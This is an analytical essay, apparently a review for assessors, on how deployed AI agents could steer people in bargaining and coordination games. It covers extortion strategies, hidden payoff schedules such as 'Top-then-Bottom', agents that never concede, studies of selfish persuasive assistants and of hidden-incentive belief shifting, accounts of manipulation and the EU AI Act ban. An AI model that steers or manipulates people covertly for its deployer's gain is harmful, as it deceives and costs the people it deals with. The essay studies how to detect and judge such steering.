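An agent that can talk may not need to teach through its moves. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people to play a five-round game in groups of about five. In each round, everyone received 10 tokens and chose how many to contribute to preventing a flood. If a group contributed at least 6 tokens per person, its members kept their remaining tokens. Otherwise, they had an 80% chance of losing everything from that round.

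In most groups, each person made a provisional choice, then chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds and made a final choice. Some assistants encouraged higher contributions and others lower ones. Personalized assistants adapted their arguments to how the person had divided resources with others in an earlier test.

| Assistant | Average contribution | Rounds in which the group reached its target | Average bonus |
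|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 of 5 | $0.68 |
| Cooperative | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative, personalized | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish, personalized | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistants raised contributions in the first round, but the effect faded even though people chatted with them in every round. The selfish assistants had a larger effect, which remained significant throughout the game. People who used the personalized selfish assistant earned 28% less than those with no assistant, and they did not correct this over five rounds of poor results.

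The comparison between the two kinds of assistant is not quite even. The selfish assistants typically suggested cutting contributions by 2 or 3 tokens, while the cooperative ones suggested adding about 1. Groups without an assistant already averaged slightly more than the 6 tokens they needed, so there was little to gain from contributing more. The selfish assistants also talked to people in every round, so the experiment does not show whether their effect would last after the conversations stopped.

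Møller and colleagues warn that selfish behavior may be easier to entrench than cooperation. In a division game, if arguments persuade a person to demand 4 while the agent demands 6, even a few rounds could be enough for the two to settle into that convention.

### What an assessor should check

An assessor should first find out how much of the agent's payoff people can see. Extortion is hard to recognize from a single decision, but people in the 2014 experiment could compare both sides' choices over many rounds. In the steering experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, participants saw only their own costs. Testing the agent with its payoff visible and with it hidden would show how much its success depends on concealment. If people give way only when they can't see the agent's share, its results will probably worsen once customers start comparing terms.

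The test should also tell people what the real product will tell them about their partner, because the effect of knowing that the partner is a machine is hard to predict. Knowing this made people more accepting of extortion over 500 rounds, but *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people facing an AI made decisions that lowered payoffs in all five of its games. The effect also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while participants in Japan treated both alike.

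The weaker party could not leave in any of the extortion experiments, so the results may overstate what an agent could earn from customers who have alternatives. After the game, Becks and Milinski asked players how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Partners gave generous players an average of 2.0, and gave extortioners in the version with one eligible player an average of 5.1. An assessor should therefore measure how many customers return as well as how much the agent earns from those who stay.

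Finally, a test should last about as long as the relationship it is meant to represent. The extortionate strategy that did badly over 60 rounds did well over 500 rounds against people who knew they faced a computer. If people are still becoming more compliant when a test ends, the agent's average result will understate what it could eventually gain.

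## From one partner to a convention shared by many people

An agent that teaches one person to give way has changed only one relationship. If people in a population keep meeting new partners, the agent alone takes the losses from teaching, but most of the benefit goes to others.

Suppose 1,000 buyers and 1,000 sellers meet in random pairs every round to play the 4-or-6 game, and by custom the sellers demand 6 and the buyers 4. One buyer's agent starts demanding 6 and gives up 4 per round by doing so. Assume, generously, that a single clash makes a seller concede from then on. Any buyer who demands 6 then gets 2 more from each meeting with that seller, but the agent meets the same seller only about once in 1,000 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent's own later gain from that seller is worth about 2, while the gain available to all buyers together is worth about 2,000. In practice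 the seller would not concede, because the other 999 buyers still demand 4.

*Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) makes the same argument about anonymous random matching. Players are unlikely to meet a current partner again soon, or even anyone who has dealt with that partner's later partners. If the population is large enough relative to the players' patience, it is not worth sacrificing payoff to influence a partner.

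Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, found an exception by adding one rational player to a large population of people who learn from their own encounters. This learning can be contagious, so the rational player sometimes has a reason to accept a loss now. Suppose people choose between two file formats, and matching on A is worth 3 while matching on B is worth 1. Someone who remembers their last three partners will use A if even one of them did. So a single person who always uses A converts each partner for three encounters, and those partners convert others.

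Ellison found that in games with two actions per player, the dynamics favor the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is roughly the safer one for players who are unsure what others will do. Format A is risk-dominant here, but the two conventions of the 4-or-6 game tie, because in either one the player who gets 6 would lose 2 by deviating and the player who gets 4 would lose 4. Without fixed roles, teaching people to demand 4 also tends to undo itself, because each person who learns to do so gives everyone else a reason to demand 6.

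### How memory and information decide which convention lasts

In Peyton Young's 1993 bargaining model, one convention can outlast another even though nobody is trying to teach. Each player looks at a random sample of recent deals, plays the best response to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. A convention ends when enough mistakes turn up in someone's sample, so the convention that takes the most mistakes to upset survives in the long run.

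Suppose sellers sample 30 past deals and buyers sample 10. If the custom gives sellers 6 and buyers 4, the easiest way to upset it is for a buyer to see 7 deals in which the seller demanded only 4. If the custom gives buyers 6, a buyer will settle for 4 after seeing just 4 deals in which the seller demanded 6. With mistakes in 1% of deals, a sample of 10 contains at least 4 mistakes about twice in a million draws, and at least 7 about once in a trillion. The better-informed side therefore tends to keep a convention that favors it, which agrees with the Red King effect.

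If players can also demand 5 and both sides sample 30 deals, an even split lasts longer than a 6–4 split, because upsetting it takes 7 mistakes rather than 6. If the sellers sample 60 deals instead, upsetting the split in their favor takes 11 mistakes, so that split lasts longer than the even one. When players can demand any amount and value each unit equally, the long-run shares are proportional to the sample sizes, so samples of 30 and 20 lead to shares of 6 and 4.

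A long record would give an AI agent this advantage even if it had no plan to steer anyone. But the necessary mistakes are so rare that the advantage may take far longer to appear than any product lasts.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, consider players who predict their partner's best response and choose the best reply to it. Once a convention is established, this single step of foresight doesn't change what they demand, since a buyer who expects a seller to demand 6 still does best to demand 4.

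### One AI policy in many encounters

A company that deploys the same agent to many people escapes the lone teacher's problem, because it collects the later gains from all of its encounters. How much it gains depends on how many of people's encounters involve the agent. A simple calculation needs these assumptions:

- The population is large, people meet at random, and they have no roles such as buyer and seller.
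- A share a of each person's encounters is with AI agents, which always demand 6 and meet only people.
- People cannot tell AI agents from other people, and every encounter has the payoffs of the 4-or-6 game.
- People learn from experience until both demands earn them the same, or until everyone makes the better one.

If a share p of people demand 6, a person meets a demand for 6 with probability a + (1 − a)p. Both demands earn the same when this equals one third, which gives:

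p = (1 − 3a) / (3(1 − a))

AI earnings per encounter = 6(1 − p) = 4/(1 − a)

These formulas hold up to a share of one third. Beyond that, everyone demands 4.

| Share of people's encounters that are with AI | People who demand 6 | AI earns | People earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 33% | 4.00 | 4 |
| 10% | 26% | 4.44 | 4 |
| 20% | 17% | 5.00 | 4 |
| 30% | 5% | 5.71 | 4 |
| One third or more | 0% | 6.00 | 4 |

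When the agent takes part in 20% of encounters, one sixth of people still demand 6. This mix is stable because if more people demanded 6, demanding 4 would become the better choice. There is no sudden tipping point, and an agent with 1% of encounters earns only 4.04.

People's average earnings stay at 4, so an assessor who looked only at that average would miss the effect. At an AI share of 20%, people average 4.17 per encounter with each other and 3.33 with the AI. The AI can gain without lowering people's overall average because fewer encounters end in a clash, where both sides earn nothing. Clashes fall from 11% to about 6% of people's encounters.

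The AI's gain also depends on AI agents never meeting each other. If they met each other as often as people met them, they would face the same mix of demands as people do. They would earn 4 at any share up to one third, and only 3 at a share of one half. An assessor should therefore check whether AI agents will soon be on both sides of the deal.

The result is different if people already have a convention based on roles. Suppose whoever arrives first demands 6 and the other person demands 4, so that people average 5 over time. AI agents that always demand 6, and arrive first half the time, get 6 from people who arrive second and nothing from people who arrive first. They average 3, less than the 5 they would get by following the convention. Once they account for more than a third of encounters, people who arrive first also do better by demanding 4. The AI then earns 6 and people's average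 falls to 4. In this case the one-third share is a real tipping point, and the company has to accept lower earnings until its agents reach it.

### When people can tell AI from human partners

If people know which partners are AI agents, they can keep separate expectations for them and go on treating each other as before. Every AI agent demands 6, so conceding to AI agents is the better choice even if only one encounter in a hundred is with one. In this model, disclosure helps the company because its AI earns 6 whatever the share of encounters that involve AI.

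Disclosure also lets people refuse the AI's terms without disrupting their dealings with each other. If more than a third of people refuse, the company would earn more by demanding 4.

People still learn more slowly when few of their deals are with an AI. Someone who makes one deal a day, meets an AI in one deal out of 100, and needs 11 clashes before giving way would take about three years to reach that point. Reviews or conversations with other customers could make this much quicker.

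An assessor can tell which case applies from how people treat one another. If people cannot distinguish AI partners from human ones, an AI share of 20% should lead them to demand 6 from each other 17% of the time instead of 33%. If they can, only their behavior toward AI should change.

Labeling a program as an AI may not be enough for people to form a separate convention for it. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, asked groups of three people and one program to contribute to a shared account. Among 236 participants, calling the program an AI instead of a person changed contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100. People saw only the group's total, so they could not connect any contribution to the AI and could hardly have learned to treat it differently.

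### Committed minorities

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a determined minority must be to replace a convention among people. They recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They gained money if the names matched and lost money if not. Each person saw only their own and their partner's choices. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

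In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed to change the convention was 21%, and in one pair of groups, the group that succeeded had just one more confederate than the group that failed.

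A quarter of a group can be enough to spread a new name because some people will, by chance, encounter it several times in a short period. Centola and colleagues found that a model in which people respond to about their last 12 encounters predicted 80% of choices. If a quarter of partners use the new name, a person has about a 1.4% chance of seeing it in more than half of 12 encounters. At 15%, the chance is about 0.07%. Each person who switches then makes the new name more common. In the model, the share needed rises when people remember more encounters but stays well below half. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure.

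The threshold from the naming game should not be applied to the 4-or-6 game, where people who give way to a demand for 6 start demanding 4 and so do not add to the minority demanding 6. The players in the naming game also had no conflict over which name was better, and the confederates did not need to earn anything. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues showed in 2021 that measurable features of a population can predict where its tipping point lies. An assessor would do better to estimate the threshold for the specific situation.

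Language models' thresholds vary greatly, which is a problem for using them to simulate the population. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a similar naming game, usually played by 24 copies of one model. Each agent saw its last few encounters, and gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. All four models tested formed shared conventions. Even when individual agents had no initial preference between two names, groups tended to settle on a particular one.

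The researchers then added agents that always used the other name. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. With one model, groups abandoned the less favored name even without any of these agents.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer comparisons still find differences between models and people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and could estimate a threshold for seven. None of the seven thresholds fell within the human range of 21% to 25%. Real social networks add uncertainty, because *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) notes that no earlier work had measured a language-model population's threshold on a network.

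Critics have also suggested that the models might be reproducing accounts of such experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim of the original study was to examine how the models behave in a standard setting, not whether conventions would emerge under arbitrary conditions. That is a fair defense of the study, but it gives a developer no reason to use such models as stand-ins for customers.

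### Groups that mix people and AI agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 24 in which from none to three quarters of the members were AI agents. Members met in random pairs for 40 rounds and described the same abstract shape, trying to match their partner's description.

With 12.5% agents, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group, and the agents tended to adapt to the people. With 33.3% agents, the descriptions were 23% less alike, and people moved toward the agents' language more than the agents moved toward theirs. With 75% agents, agreement recovered, but the groups converged on the agents' language. For example, people had described the shape as a sitting rabbit, whereas the groups dominated by agents listed triangles and squares.

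The agents had no preferred outcome. They had influence because copies of the same model started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. When Chen and colleagues told agents in the 33.3% condition to stick to their own wording, the agents' influence on the underlying ideas, relative to their influence on vocabulary, more than doubled, but agreement fell by almost 10%.

People were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they believed to be an AI, except in the 75% condition, where they were more willing. People in that condition also agreed less with the final description. The 75% condition had only six people and the 12.5% condition had only three agents, so the exact shares of agents at which the pattern changed are uncertain.

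An AI that holds firm can also leave the better option to people. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 20 chose repeatedly between two roads, each of which took 20 minutes plus 4 for every traveler on it. A message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that others might switch to it. The AI agents mostly stayed on the crowded road to avoid the rush they expected. In groups with 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the other road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

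As in the 4-or-6 game, each traveler did best by choosing differently from most others, and people adapted to a block of agents that behaved alike. The agents lost because they stuck to the worse option. Deploying many copies of an agent therefore magnifies the effects of a bad policy as well as those of a good one.

### Whether the behavior outlasts the machine

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people keep using a strategy after the machine that found it is gone. Their 1,155 participants made ten moves through networks whose links added or subtracted points. The best strategy, which people rarely discover, was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each.

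The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned the best strategy. Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine.

In 9 of the 15 populations that started with machines, people used the strategy in every later generation. In the other 6, it appeared and then died out. Only 1 of the 15 all-human populations found it. Of the first people who could learn from others, 90% chose to learn from a machine. In a simulation, the machines' benefit disappeared when players copied someone at random instead of a high scorer.

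Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts if people would seldom find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works better. In the deployment example, always demanding 6 does not meet the last condition, although it may appear to. With an AI share of 20%, people might see the AI earning 5 and copy it, but they would earn only 4 because they also meet AI agents. With an AI share of one half, they would earn 3.

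The reason the network strategy lasted would not apply to conceding to the AI. If a company withdrew its agents after every person had learned to demand 4, demanding 6 would immediately earn more, and people without roles would drift back to demanding 6 a third of the time. Conventions on names or file formats can survive the agents' withdrawal because each person still gains by matching the others. A company could find out which kind of convention it has created by pausing the agent for some groups of customers and recording what those customers then demand from each other.

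## Judging when steering is manipulation

A math tutor and a swindler both choose their behavior for its effect on what someone learns. Evidence that an AI agent steers people therefore does not show that it manipulates them. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their accounts give different answers in these four cases:

- Open demand: an agent in the 4-or-6 game demands 6 in every round until the person gives way.
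- Top-then-Bottom: an optimizer in the three-action game plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500, here against a person who judges each action by its total so far.
- Fair trustee: the trustee trained by Dezfouli and colleagues repays people generously at first so that they will send more, and aims to equalize total earnings.
- Helper: the machine built by Isa, Ratliff and Burden varies how it reacts to people in order to find the outcome they like best.

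### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that appear in definitions of manipulation.

The first is an incentive, which a system has if changing a person raises the reward it gets in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path that runs from the system's actions through the person to its reward. All four cases have such a path. In the open demand, for example, the agent's demands change what the person expects and therefore demands, which changes the agent's reward. But a tutoring program rewarded when students improve also has such a path, so an incentive is weak evidence of manipulation by itself.

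Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it makes sense to describe it as planning how its behavior will serve some objective. One definition they review requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. An agent that compares conceding with holding out, and predicts that the person will give way, meets all four conditions. A program that can only demand 6 does not, even though its behavior looks the same. Carroll and colleagues stress that developers are responsible in either case.

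Covertness is how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to change them. They may not know what method the system uses, how it was trained or even that it exists, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general rule can settle which of these matters. Harm means that the person is worse off than they would have been without the system's action, so measuring it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise.

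The main weakness of this list is that it leaves open which combination of its items amounts to manipulation. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition that doesn't require it would cover a system that once did something covert and harmful by chance while trying random actions.

### Hidden influence and open pressure

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) calls their version of the idea especially influential.

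The open demand does not fit this description, because the person sees every demand and can soon tell that the agent is not conceding. Top-then-Bottom is harder to classify. The person sees every move but not the plan, and the plan works because they keep counting Mid's old losses. But anyone who looked back over the last 20 rounds would notice that Mid had become the best choice. The fair trustee and the helper both count as manipulation if people do not realize why the machine reacts as it does, even if they end up better off.

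Many tactics that people call manipulative, such as guilt trips and nagging, are not hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target sees through it. If a company uses the same schedule on 100 customers and one of them works it out, this account implies that the company manipulated only 99, even though it treated all of them alike. Klenk also warns that policymakers who accept this account may try to educate the public when they should be restraining the companies.

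Carroll and colleagues defend covertness as part of what makes influence manipulative by classing open influence as either persuasion or coercion. Someone who knows about the influence is persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. They cite a definition of coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option. In the open demand, the person chooses between 4 and nothing, so whether this is coercion depends on what they could get elsewhere. Someone who can get 5 from another partner has another acceptable option.

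The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a view on which manipulation includes pressure that falls short of coercion. The open demand fits this view well, because refusing lowers the person's payoff by 4 in every round. But a shopkeeper who will not lower a price also fits it, and few people would call that manipulation. An account based on pressure needs some way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary firmness, and it also does not explain what pressure has in common with trickery.

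### Indifference to a person's reasons

On Klenk's alternative, whether influence is manipulative depends on how the influencer chooses its method. In the 2021 version, an influencer acts manipulatively if it aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons they may have for doing so. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, restates the view so that it applies to systems without intentions. The test is whether the goal of revealing reasons explains why the system influences people as it does. A recommender that shows whatever keeps people watching fails this test, even if nobody designed it to mislead.

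On Klenk's view, by contrast, the agent that makes the open demand acts manipulatively. Its persistence gives the person a good reason to concede, because 4 is better than nothing, but an agent trained only to maximize its payoff would have used any other method that worked better. Klenk also counts it as manipulation when a politician offers voters sound arguments only because sound arguments win elections.

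This makes the account very broad. An agent that offers an even split because even splits earned the most reward in training is just as indifferent to people's reasons as one that demands 6. Klenk acknowledges that the account risks classing too many AI systems as manipulative. It does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and Klenk suspects that parents often manipulate young children permissibly. That makes the breadth easier to accept, but it also means that knowing an agent is manipulative does little to settle whether anyone should stop it.

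Klenk suggests comparing the method a system chose with the one it would have chosen if its aim were to reveal reasons. In the open demand, an agent with that aim would announce at the start that it will always demand 6. In the earlier example, the person gave way only after 11 rounds of conflict. If they had believed such an announcement, they would have earned 44 more and the agent 66 more. An assessor can let the agent send such messages and see whether it does so honestly.

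### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies the accounts to the four cases. It assumes that people do not know the machine's objective and that the first three machines were trained or planned only for results.

| Case | Hidden influence | Pressure | Indifference to reasons | Harm to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open demand | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the baseline |
| Top-then-Bottom | Probably | No | Yes | Depends on the baseline |
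| Fair trustee | Yes | Slight | Yes | Depends on how much they send |
| Helper | Yes | No | Doubtful | None, if it works |

The helper is a doubtful case of manipulation on Klenk's view because it has no target behavior for the person. It moves toward whatever they turn out to prefer, and they can see how each position affects their cost.

The accounts differ most on the open demand. It leads to the worse convention for the person and is the easiest kind of steering to carry out, but it is not manipulation under the most influential account. The helper is manipulative under that account, even though it does what the person wants. Someone who tests only for covertness would therefore miss the agent that leaves people worst off.

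Even if steering is manipulation, it may not be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trickery in games and athletic contests may not be wrong, so the Top-then-Bottom schedule could be acceptable between two players who have agreed to compete. A worker whose employer stops paying bonuses has made no such agreement. The entry also reports Anne Barnhill's argument that, for many practical purposes, identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem matters more than agreeing on a definition. This is good advice for an assessor, who can measure several of these features separately without first deciding which account of manipulation is right.

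### Removing the model of the person

One way to look for intent is to run the agent with and without its model of how people learn. Against a person who judges by totals, the Top-then-Bottom optimizer averages 0.9 per round. Without a model of the learner, it would have to use its best commitment and earn about 0. The difference is its gain from predicting that person.

Carroll and colleagues discuss a related idea, checking whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. An assessor could train one copy of the agent with partners who learn and another with partners who replay recorded choices whatever the agent does. If only the first copy accepts early losses, it is probably doing so to teach its partners.

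The test has to include retraining the agent without the learner model, because an agent that practiced against one may have learned tactics that it will keep using after the developer switches the model off. Even with retraining, the test gives misleading results in two of the four cases. A program that always demands 6 behaves the same without a model, so the test finds no difference. The helper is useless if it cannot infer what the person wants, so removing the model makes a large difference. The test measures how much an agent relies on understanding people, which is only part of what matters in judging manipulation.

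### Choosing a baseline for harm

Measured harm depends heavily on the baseline, so the next table gives two baselines for each of the first three cases. In the open demand case, the person had been getting 6 per round for 20 rounds before the agent changed its behavior.

| Case | Person receives | Baseline that shows more harm | Baseline that shows less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open demand, next 100 rounds | 356 | 600, if the old convention had continued | 400, if the person had conceded at once |
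| Top-then-Bottom, 1,000 rounds | 0 | 550, from the best reply to every move | 0, if the optimizer had used its best commitment |
| Fair trustee, one round in which the person sends 8 of 20 | 18 | 20, from sending nothing | 12, if the trustee had returned nothing |

The 550 is not a realistic alternative, because an optimizer facing someone who always found the best reply would not have used this schedule.

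The row for the fair trustee assumes that the trustee equalizes earnings within the round. If the person sends s units, the two sides have 20 + 2s in total, and each ends up with 10 + s. The person therefore ends up with more than their original 20 units only if they send more than 10. A fair split can still leave the person worse off than if they had not taken part.

In the helper's case, suppose again that the best actions are both 0 and the machine's first guess for its own action is 0.4. If the machine kept that guess, the person's cost could not fall below 0.08. The machine lowers the cost to 0 by finding its best action.

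Carroll and colleagues explain that a person's starting point is a poor baseline because people change without any manipulation, and many of those changes are good for them. Researchers have tried to estimate how people would have changed without the system, but "without the system" can mean with a random system, a competitor's or none at all. For an agent that bargains, a useful baseline is the same agent without its model of the person, because the comparison shows what the modeling added. An assessor should also report the person's best outside option, and should choose both baselines before seeing the results, since a company could otherwise pick the one that makes its product look harmless.

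### Why low regret does not show that no harm was done

In Top-then-Bottom, the person's external regret is 0 but their swap regret is 450, so swap regret detects harm that external regret does not. It still fails to detect almost all of the harm in the open demand. Over the 20 rounds of the old convention and the 100 rounds after it, the person demanded 6 in 31 rounds and earned 120 from them. Demanding 4 in those rounds would have earned 124. In the other 89 rounds, they demanded 4, which was the best reply to the agent's demand of 6. Their swap regret is therefore only 4, although they earned 244 less than if the old convention had continued. As before, this is because both measures take the agent's demands as given.

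Regret can also be high when a machine is helping. While the helper tests its guess of 0.4 by moving in step with the person, the person does best at −0.2, yet their regret there is 0.02. If the person moved, the machine would follow, as in the human-led outcome in the experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, so moving to 0 would raise the person's cost from 0.04 to 0.08.

Swap regret is most informative when an agent is suspected of exploiting how a person weighs past rounds. A high value shows that the person missed better choices, but the cause may be inattention or the agent's reactions rather than a plan to exploit them.

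### Telling people what the agent is doing

If steering depends on concealment, it should weaken when people learn about it. To test this, an assessor can randomly split people into two groups, tell one group the agent's objective and method, and compare the two groups' choices.

Disclosure would ruin the Top-then-Bottom schedule. A person who knew about the switch would play Mid from round 501, and the optimizer would end with a loss of 1,000 instead of a gain of up to 900. Disclosure might make the open demand work even better, because people who know the agent will never concede have more reason to give way at once, though some would refuse on principle.

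Disclosure could also help the fair trustee. If people believed that the trustee would equalize earnings, each would expect 10 + s from sending s units. They would earn the most, 30, by sending all 20, so the trustee would not need its early generosity. This is good evidence that an honest explanation could have replaced the steering. The helper should reach the same outcome whether or not people know about it, since the best outcome for them has not changed.

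People may misunderstand or disbelieve a disclosure, so whether their behavior changes afterward does not settle whether they were manipulated. In the experiment by Isa, Wu and colleagues, an accurate map of costs led people to make worse choices because it left out how the AI would react. Disclosure therefore has to cover the agent's reactions as well as its current terms.

### Why people's own reports are not enough

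*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, NeurIPS 2024) found that asking people whether they noticed any influence can reveal very little. Participants had an AI's help in deciding questions such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or would commit another crime. The AI recommended an answer and showed how much each piece of information had counted toward it.

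Li and Yin fitted a small neural network to the choices of 272 people across four tasks and used it to find explanations that would push new participants toward answers the researchers chose. They didn't change the AI's recommendations, and each altered explanation still had to support its recommendation. In one version, they tried to make people's decisions unfair to particular groups, for example by sex or race. Compared with standard explanations, the altered ones made decisions significantly less fair on one of two measures in three of the tasks, and the result in the fourth was borderline. In another version, they tried to help people rely on the AI only when it was likely to be right, and accuracy rose in three of the four tasks.

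In both versions, people rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones, so Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. This evidence is indirect, because each person saw only one kind of explanation. But it does show that satisfaction ratings cannot be used to distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering.

Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people directly whether a system changed their behavior can prompt them to say yes.

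Some researchers therefore measure changes in belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward a hidden objective. It builds on Shen and colleagues' finding that AI agents with hidden incentives could shift people's beliefs during everyday conversations about advice. The new study measures such shifts to test whether an interface that exposes manipulative tactics can counter them.

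In a division game, an assessor could ask people before and after playing what they expect the agent to demand and what share they think is fair. A change in what they expect may not be a sign of manipulation, because someone who comes to expect a demand of 6 from an agent that always demands 6 has learned the truth. A change in what they consider fair, or a false belief that other customers accept 4, would be more worrying. Such laboratory studies mostly capture short-term effects, partly because researchers have to avoid causing lasting harm, so they provide little evidence about conventions that form over months.

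### What the EU prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to materially distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

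All of these conditions must be met. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers added the words about effect during drafting, so a company cannot avoid the ban by showing that it did not intend to distort behavior. The technique must still be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the law was final, proposed judging manipulation by incentives, intent and covertness, but warned that covertness is a proxy that can mislead.

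The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory, and the Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later. A later version, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is dated 29 July 2025. The ban remains in force, but Article 5 has grown. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 added two paragraphs. The new paragraphs cover AI systems that produce sexual images without consent or child abuse material, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

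The experiments themselves fall outside the law. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A product that used the same methods on customers would be covered, and the four cases would probably fare as follows:

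| Case, if deployed to customers | Could the ban reach it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Open demand | Unlikely | The person can make an informed decision |
| Top-then-Bottom | Possibly | Showing significant harm and a manipulative technique |
| Fair trustee | Unlikely | Significant harm |
| Helper | No, if it works as intended | No harm |

Courts or regulators could read the text differently, and details of the product would also matter. An agent that demands 6 and falsely says it has no authority to accept less is deceptive, which removes one obstacle. A schedule like Top-then-Bottom that determined someone's wages could cause significant harm even if each round involved a small sum.

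The ban therefore does little about the open demand, the simplest way for an agent to get the better convention. A company could comply and still deploy an agent that never accepts less than 6. The Act's transparency rules do not solve this problem, because telling customers that they are dealing with an AI does not tell them what it is trying to achieve or whether it would back down.
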